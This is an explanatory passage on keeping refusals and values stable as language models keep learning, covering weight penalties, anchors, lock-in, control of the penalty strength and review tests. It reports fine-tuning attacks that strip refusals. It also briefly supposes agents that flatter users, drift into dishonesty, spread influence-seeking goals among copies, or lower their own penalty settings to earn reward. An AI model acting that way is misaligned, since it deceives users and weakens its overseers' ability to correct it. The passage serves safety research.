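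A weight penalty needs no old data during later training. *Maslow's Hammer Hypothesis for Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that weight penalties can also do better than interleaving old and new examples when the tasks are moderately similar.

Weight constraints can also be combined with other methods. Kim, Won and colleagues added theirs to SEAL, which selects training examples that are compatible with safety. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average attack success rate fell from 10.3% to 1.0%, and math accuracy rose from 45.2% to 48.7%.

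### Constraining weights and activity together

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* introduces coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC). The weight constraint uses X, the inputs that a layer receives when the model correctly refuses harmful prompts. It allows only weight changes ΔW for which ΔW·X is close to zero, so the layer's output on those inputs barely changes. The weights can still move a long way in other directions. The activation constraint uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations into simpler features. Throughout the new training, it penalises changes on harmful prompts in the 100 features most closely tied to refusals.

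The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judged unsafe, averaged over training on film reviews, news topics and mathematics. (Two of the published averages don't match the scores behind them, so these are recalculated.)

| Model | No protection | Weights only | Activity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
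| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

Most of the safety benefit came from the weight constraint. On Mistral, using it alone was safer than combining it with the activation constraint, although average accuracy on the new tasks was lower (82.2% against 86.2%). If every matrix in the network satisfied ΔW·X = 0 exactly, no layer's input could change on those prompts, and the activation constraint would add nothing there. CWAC constrains only one matrix per layer, in the middle layers, so the other weights can still change the inputs. At least for these models, changed inputs seem to be a real problem, but a smaller one than the theoretical argument suggests.

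### Constraining a few tokens

According to *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a global penalty on changes in a model's output can fail whether it is weak or strong. A weak penalty lets the model lose confidence in the tokens that begin refusals, while a strong one restricts changes to every token, so the model can't learn the new task.

Their method, PACT, penalises changes only in the tokens that matter most for safety. To find these tokens, they compared a safety-trained model with its pretrained version and took the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most on harmful requests, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the scores of these tokens in the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B cut the success rate of attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same for random tokens had almost no effect.

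PACT also corrects the predictions of the reference model, the frozen safe model whose probabilities it is meant to preserve. If a training example contains a harmful answer, the safe model becomes less likely to refuse as it processes more of that answer. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions the safe model makes when given the answer without the request.

Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 news-classification examples and 500 harmful ones. Each row from the third onwards adds one feature to the row above.

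| Penalty | Task accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| On all tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| On safety tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Stronger for more important tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Corrected reference | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| Correction fades later in the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Correcting the reference produced the largest improvement, while restricting the penalty to safety tokens reduced the attack success rate by only 4 points. A penalty on all tokens might also work well with a corrected reference, but the table does not include that combination. When the training data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate only from 7% to 8%, so the main result concerns resistance to harmful data rather than ordinary forgetting. A list of words like "cannot" is also specific to refusals.

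### Constraining directions

The weight-space reparameterisation by Kim, Won and colleagues is closer to CWAC's weight constraint. It rewrites each layer's weights in new coordinates and freezes the coordinates that matter most for refusals.

On Llama-2-13B-Chat, this reduced the average attack success rate after mathematics training from 10.0% to 1.4% and raised mathematics accuracy from 45.9% to 49.6%. AsFT, which penalises weight changes that stray from a direction associated with safety, reduced the attack success rate to 0.9%, but the model then solved only 28.4% of the problems. The benefit was small on newer models that had lost little safety to begin with, such as Qwen2.5-7B, where the attack success rate fell from 3.6% to 2.7%.

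Freezing 1% of the coordinates in Llama-2-7B-Chat worked as well as freezing 10%, with attack success rates of 6.8% and 6.9%. This may be because refusals depend on very few directions. But switching to new coordinates can also affect training by itself, because optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each coordinate separately. The main ablation doesn't include a run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen, which would separate the two explanations.

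We can't rank these methods from the published scores, because results for the same method differ widely between studies. AsFT appears in all three studies, but after mathematics training with it, Llama-2-7B-Chat solved 57.4% of problems in the CWAC study and 19.7% in Kim, Won and colleagues'. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 70.8% and 41.2%, respectively. None of the three studies compared its method with EWC, so nobody knows how much of the methods' advantage a well-tuned EWC penalty on all the weights would match.

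## How would protection run over a lifetime, and when should it be loosened?

EWC, SI and MAS were designed for a series of separate tasks and a trainer who knows when each one ends. When an agent learns on the job, nothing marks the end of a task, so its designer has to decide when to measure importance, on which examples, how often to repeat the measurement, and whether to move the anchor each time.

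### Protection without task boundaries

In *Task-Free Continual Learning*, Rahaf Aljundi, Klaas Kelchtermans and Tinne Tuytelaars set rules for when MAS should update its importance measurements and its anchor. Their system tracks the loss over the most recent training steps. When the average and variance are both low, it measures how important each weight is and moves the anchor to the current weights. It measures again only after the loss has risen well above that plateau and settled again. Such a rise suggests that the data have changed. The system measures importance on a store of up to 100 examples that the network finds hard. It averages each new set of importances with all the earlier ones, because adding them up would make the penalty grow until training became unstable.

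One test of the rules trained a network to tell actors apart, using six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* in order. Accuracy began to fall after the third episode without the penalty, but kept rising with it and ended up matching that of a network trained on the same material in shuffled order. The penalty sometimes slowed adaptation, especially when the new data were more representative than the old.

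An engineer protecting values would have to change most of these rules. A plateau in the loss shows only that the network has learned its recent material. An assistant that has learned to flatter its users also has a low, steady loss, so the system would consolidate the flattery. The store of hard examples would tend to leave out cases that involve firmly held values, because the model handles them with little loss. Averaging would also leave a value that came up in only one of 100 measurements with 1% of its original importance.

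It would be safer to measure the importance of values separately, once the agent has finished value training and passed its tests. The engineer would use a fixed reference set that includes rare situations, and keep that set for the agent's whole life. The engineer could still use the plateau rule to protect skills.

The importances for values would need renewing, because they go out of date as other weights change. No experiment has established how often. The engineer could reasonably decide when to renew them by nudging a few weights and checking whether the stored importances still predict how much the answers on the reference set change. The engineer should test the agent's values before each renewal, to avoid protecting bad habits it has picked up since the last one.

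### Fixed and moving anchors

Over a long life, the position of the anchor matters even more than the timing. Suppose an agent goes through 1,000 phases of learning, and each phase pushes one value-relevant weight in the same direction, hard enough to move it 0.01 from its anchor before the penalty balances the push.

| Anchor | Importance | Movement after 1,000 phases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Constant | 0.01 |
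| Reset after each phase | Constant | 10 |
| Reset after each phase | Levels off, as in online EWC with γ = 0.95 | about 0.56 |
| Reset after each phase | Grows in proportion to the number of phases | about 0.075 |

With a fixed anchor, the weight is already at the balance point when the second phase begins, so it goes no further. If the anchor moves to the latest weights after every phase, each phase adds another 0.01. Growing importance reduces this movement. If the importance in phase k is k times its original level, that phase moves the weight by 0.01/k, and the total is

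0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075.

*Task-Free Continual Learning* combines a moving anchor with averaged importances, as in the second row, where the weight drifts furthest.

Pushes in random directions would mostly cancel out. Even with a moving anchor and constant importance, the weight would typically end up only about 0.3 from where it started (0.01 × √1,000). The danger comes from steady pressure in one direction, as in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's CodeBot example, where users keep rewarding compliance.

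The weight in the last row becomes very hard to move, which makes this option a worse compromise than it looks. By the thousandth phase, moving the weight a given distance takes a push 1,000 times as strong as in the first. This would protect mistaken values from correction as much as it protects good ones from corruption.

Schwarz and colleagues compared original EWC, which uses separate fixed anchors, with online EWC, which uses a single moving anchor. They trained a small network on five sets of shuffled digits without tuning its settings. Original EWC retained the first set better. But when the network trained for a long time on each set, staying close to the early weights made it harder to retain the most recent sets.

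A fixed anchor can also become wrong, because the best value for one weight depends on the others. In the earlier two-layer network, the score for a harmful request was v × w. If doubling w helps with a later task, keeping the old score means halving v, but a fixed anchor pulls v back towards its old value.

A designer could therefore use two penalties, one with a fixed anchor for values and one with a moving anchor for skills. In the illustration, the weight would still stop at 0.01, since the moving anchor would only slow its approach. The value anchor could move rarely, after the agent had passed a test against its original version. Comparing the agent only with its previous version would let small changes build up. If each move allowed 1% of the agent's judgements to differ from the previous version's, 100 moves could change all of them.

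### Progress & Compress

Schwarz and colleagues developed online EWC as part of Progress & Compress, a system that learns in two alternating phases. In the progress phase, a network called the active column learns a new task with no penalty on its weights. It can use features from a second network, the knowledge base, whose weights stay frozen during this phase. In the compress phase, the knowledge base learns to reproduce the active column's outputs, while online EWC protects what it learned before. The training loss in this phase is the average KL divergence between the two networks' outputs plus the online EWC penalty.

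The active column learns much faster than a network that has to protect old skills at the same time. After training on five Atari games, the active column scored 128% on a sixth and a single network with online EWC scored 57%, where 100% is the score of a network trained on that game alone. The active column's score was measured before compression. After compression, the knowledge base did much better than online EWC on several games and about as well or slightly worse on the rest.

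On 50 handwritten alphabets, Progress & Compress and online EWC scored almost the same after one pass (70.3% and 70.0%). After five passes, Progress & Compress scored 82.8% and online EWC scored 79.2%. *Continual Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Data Efficient Wireless Network Optimisation* (2024) applies the same cycle to wireless networks.

For protecting values, the main advantage is that new learning doesn't change the knowledge base until the compress phase. An engineer could test the active column before then and discard it if its values had changed. But the active column controls the agent's behaviour while it learns, and nothing holds its weights in place. Compression then copies whatever the column has learned, including any bad habits, into the knowledge base, whose anchor moves each time. A version designed to protect values would need tests before each compression and a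 fixed anchor for values in the knowledge base.

### Structural Value Alignment

Structural Value Alignment, an untested 2026 proposal, would add several parts to such a cycle. Its author, who is not a professional researcher, posted it on internet forums.

Training would begin with games in which an agent has to understand other agents' goals and vulnerabilities to succeed. Cooperation would be essential at first, then useful, and finally optional. The trainer would use the Fisher information to find the weights that matter most for value-consistent behaviour and protect them with EWC. From time to time, the agent would invent new situations that call for its values and retrain on them, which is a form of generative replay. It would then use self-distillation to learn to reproduce its own good behaviour from a slightly disturbed copy of its weights. This last step is meant to spread the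 values across the network instead of leaving them in a few protected places.

The author predicts that each round will tie the values more closely to whatever the agent has recently learned, until the agent can't bypass them without losing general ability. If so, the agent's representations of its values and its general skills should become more similar with each round. The values should also last longer than values learned through ordinary training, and they should guide behaviour even when following them leaves the agent worse off. In one proposed test, an agent has learned to share resources fairly among ten simulated agents. The trainer then removes the reward for sharing and all monitoring, and gives the agent a chance to take 80% of the resources for itself.

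The author also has serious doubts about the plan. Ramasesh and colleagues found that EWC leads tasks to share features, while replay leads them to use separate ones. Self-distillation may have a different effect from either, so the combined result is hard to predict. Earlier research also suggests that most of the benefit of self-distillation comes in the first round, so the author thinks steadily increasing integration is probably too much to expect. The values may also become tied to the wrong abilities, and subtly mistaken values could last just as well as good ones.

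The behavior of existing models is another reason for doubt. Their refusals already share neurons and directions with general skills, yet training on harmless math problems can remove many of the refusals while improving the models' math. Evidently, a model can stay competent without its values even when its values and skills use the same features.

### The case for early firmness

All these systems preserve the values an agent has when protection begins, whether or not they are good. A correction and a corruption can push the same weight in the same direction, so the designer can't use importance scores to distinguish them. The designer has to decide how firmly to protect the values and how early to start.

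The argument for keeping protection firm is that an agent may learn bad values from its work. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, considers what could happen to a language model that keeps learning after release. One post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways such a model's goals could change.

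The first is through the work. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, the agent learns from whatever helps it do its job. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about their time.

The second is through reflection. An agent may find that its goals conflict or don't cover a situation, and reinterpret those goals as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Richard Ngo calls this value systematization, and his main example is the move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. A discovery about the world could have a similar effect. For example, an agent that values conscious welfare might come to believe that consciousness, as people usually understand it, doesn't exist.

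The third is through contact with other copies. If many copies share memories or weight updates, a goal that one copy acquires can spread to the rest. Goals that involve gaining long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give a copy a reason to pass them on.

Subramani and colleagues hope that better character training, which gives a model stable dispositions, will make its goals hard to override. They also suggest repeating a small amount of this training regularly, perhaps every day before the updated model goes back into use. This would combine well with a weight penalty, since the training would renew the model's values and the penalty would resist changes to them between sessions.

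A penalty on weights directly resists only changes to weights. If an agent concludes that honesty is only a means to some other end and saves that conclusion in its notes, its behaviour may change even though no weight has moved from its anchor value. A goal that spreads through a shared memory can have the same effect. An engineer would have to monitor what the agent stores as well as what its weights encode.

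### The case for values that mature

An agent's first values may be crude, because it has them before it understands much about the situations they apply to. If an engineer protects its moral judgements too early, the agent could be stuck with bad ones, as Poole and colleagues' game-playing agents were stuck with bad value estimates.

Reflection can also improve values. Subramani and colleagues point out that it can lead someone to extend moral concern to animals, but could also lead an extreme utilitarian to favour mass murder as a way of ending suffering. They therefore want researchers to learn how to steer it. Anthropic favours reflection more openly. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, it says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them, and it asks to hear about any disagreement that remains. Subramani and colleagues infer from this that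 Anthropic expects values to be more robust after reflection.

A change is more likely to be an improvement if it comes from better understanding than if it comes from the incentives of the job. An assistant that learns why some medical questions are urgent may rightly become more willing to answer them. If it becomes more willing only because users complain about refusals, it has adapted to pressure. Its behaviour could change in the same way in both cases, so a reviewer would need to know the cause.

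### Lock-in

Protection that works too well could also preserve mistakes on a much larger scale. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought, defines lock-in as a point after which some important feature of the long-run future is much less uncertain. It argues that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve detailed values without loss and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, but it takes no firm position on how likely this is.

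Forethought's argument, which doesn't depend on EWC, relies on digital copies, error correction and close supervision, partly because learning new facts might cause an AI system's values to drift if those values are mixed in with the rest of its thinking. A reliable way to protect values during learning would remove one obstacle to lock-in, and people with bad values could use it as well as people with good ones.

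A developer can still retrain or delete a single agent with a high λ, so that agent is not locked in. Lock-in becomes a greater concern if many copies share the same values, institutions depend on them, or nobody has the power to change them. It can also happen gradually. Forethought notes that a group could start with modest stability and increase it over time. Importances that accumulate during learning could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, since each phase would make the values only slightly harder to change.

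Forethought says some stability may be necessary to protect basic human rights, or to stop someone from locking in worse values later. It suggests that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An agent designed this way would strongly resist changes to its values from the pressures of everyday work, and would have a separate, deliberate procedure for revising them.

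### Who may lower λ?

The learning algorithm should not control the penalty strength, λ. If λ were trainable, gradient descent would lower it whenever a protected weight had moved, because that would reduce the loss. An agent that could edit its own training settings might also lower λ to earn more reward. Only people outside the system should therefore be able to lower λ, and each reduction should be recorded. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another post in the series by Subramani and colleagues, similarly recommends that people keep enough control over an agent's learning to undo an update.

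Lowering λ for every value at once would expose all of them to change from whatever the agent learned next. If the engineer keeps a separate penalty for each value, as in one of Huszár's versions of EWC, they need to weaken only the penalty for the mistaken value. They can estimate in advance how much to weaken it. If a correction pushes as hard as one phase in the earlier illustration, it moves the weight by 0.01 with λ at full strength, so moving the weight by 1 would require a λ 100 times smaller.

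The engineer should make the correction on a copy of the agent, using examples chosen for the purpose, and then test all the copy's values. If the copy passes, the engineer can measure importance again, set a new anchor and restore λ. This resembles the way animals reconsolidate a recalled memory.

Forethought's signs of value drift are a better guide to when to loosen protection than the strength of the pressure from new training, since training that rewards dishonesty would also exert strong pressure. An agent has probably drifted if its new judgement plainly contradicts values that its designers stated clearly. Another sign is that an earlier version of the agent, given a faithful summary of its reasoning, is confident that the agent has broken a rule that should never be broken. A third is that the agent reaches different conclusions depending on the order in which it hears the arguments.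 If none of these signs is present, and people who understand the new evidence agree with the change, the case for allowing it is much stronger.

### Earlier versions as a check

Checking for the second of those signs requires a stored copy of the agent from before it began work. Forethought suggests starting such a copy whenever a decision is new or high-stakes, telling it only what it needs to know, and asking for its judgement. Giving several copies the facts in different orders would show whether the answer depended on how the facts were presented.

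Subramani and colleagues suggest using the earlier version more continuously. The updated agent would write its answers, but the earlier version would take over if the total divergence between their output probabilities exceeded a set limit. They hope this would teach the agent to depart from its old behaviour only where its new knowledge matters most, but they have not tested the idea.

Returning an agent to an earlier version also erases useful skills it has learned since. Restoring only its value-relevant weights would keep more of those skills, but the old weights may no longer work with the rest of the network. The earlier version may also be wrong about questions it lacks the background to understand, so its disagreement should count as evidence, not as a veto. Forethought also raises the ethical concern that repeatedly resetting AI systems could harm them if they have interests of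 their own.

### Different stiffness for different values

Some values need more protection than others. *What If AI Alignment Is a Skill, Not a State?*, a blog proposal, divides an AI system's commitments into a small fixed foundation and a second layer. The proposal borrows the distinction between choosing rules for making decisions and making decisions under those rules from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. People who disagree about almost every policy may still agree on how to settle their disagreements.

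With EWC, the engineer could give each value its own λ. Honesty towards the people who oversee the agent and willingness to accept correction would be good candidates for the highest settings, because people need both to find and fix mistakes in everything else. Views on contested moral questions could have lower settings. However, Liga and colleagues found that models use the same attention heads to judge morality, manners and prudence, so a strong penalty for one kind of judgement would also make the others harder to revise.

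### Tests that trigger a review

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing how behaviour develops over time in agents that keep learning. Evaluators would put a system through long series of simulated interactions, pausing its learning at intervals to measure its abilities and dispositions. They would use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a system in use will change. If the monitor detected dangerous or unpredictable changes, an automatic circuit-breaker would pause learning or undo it.

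They also recommend limiting how much experience a system can accumulate before its behaviour becomes too hard to predict and using contractive update rules, which bring nearby versions of a system closer together. A penalty with a fixed anchor is contractive for the weights it holds firmly because it pulls every copy of an agent back towards the same settings, an effect that is lost with a moving anchor because each copy soon has its own. This is another reason to keep the value anchor fixed between reviews.

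Even good tests can miss problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that tiny differences in experience may grow into large differences in behaviour, as in weather forecasting. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which appear only after rare experiences that the simulations left out. Testing every update to every user's copy would be too expensive.

Subramani and colleagues suggest a test specifically for reflection. An evaluator lets a model revise a list of principles, gives the revised list to a fresh copy, and repeats this until a copy makes no changes. An engineer could run this test before deciding what to protect. Principles that the model keeps rewriting may be badly worded or conflict with one another, and raising λ would not fix either problem.

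When the agent fails a test, learning should pause for human review, and λ should not change automatically. The failure shows that the agent's judgement has moved away from the reference answer, but the reference answer may be wrong.
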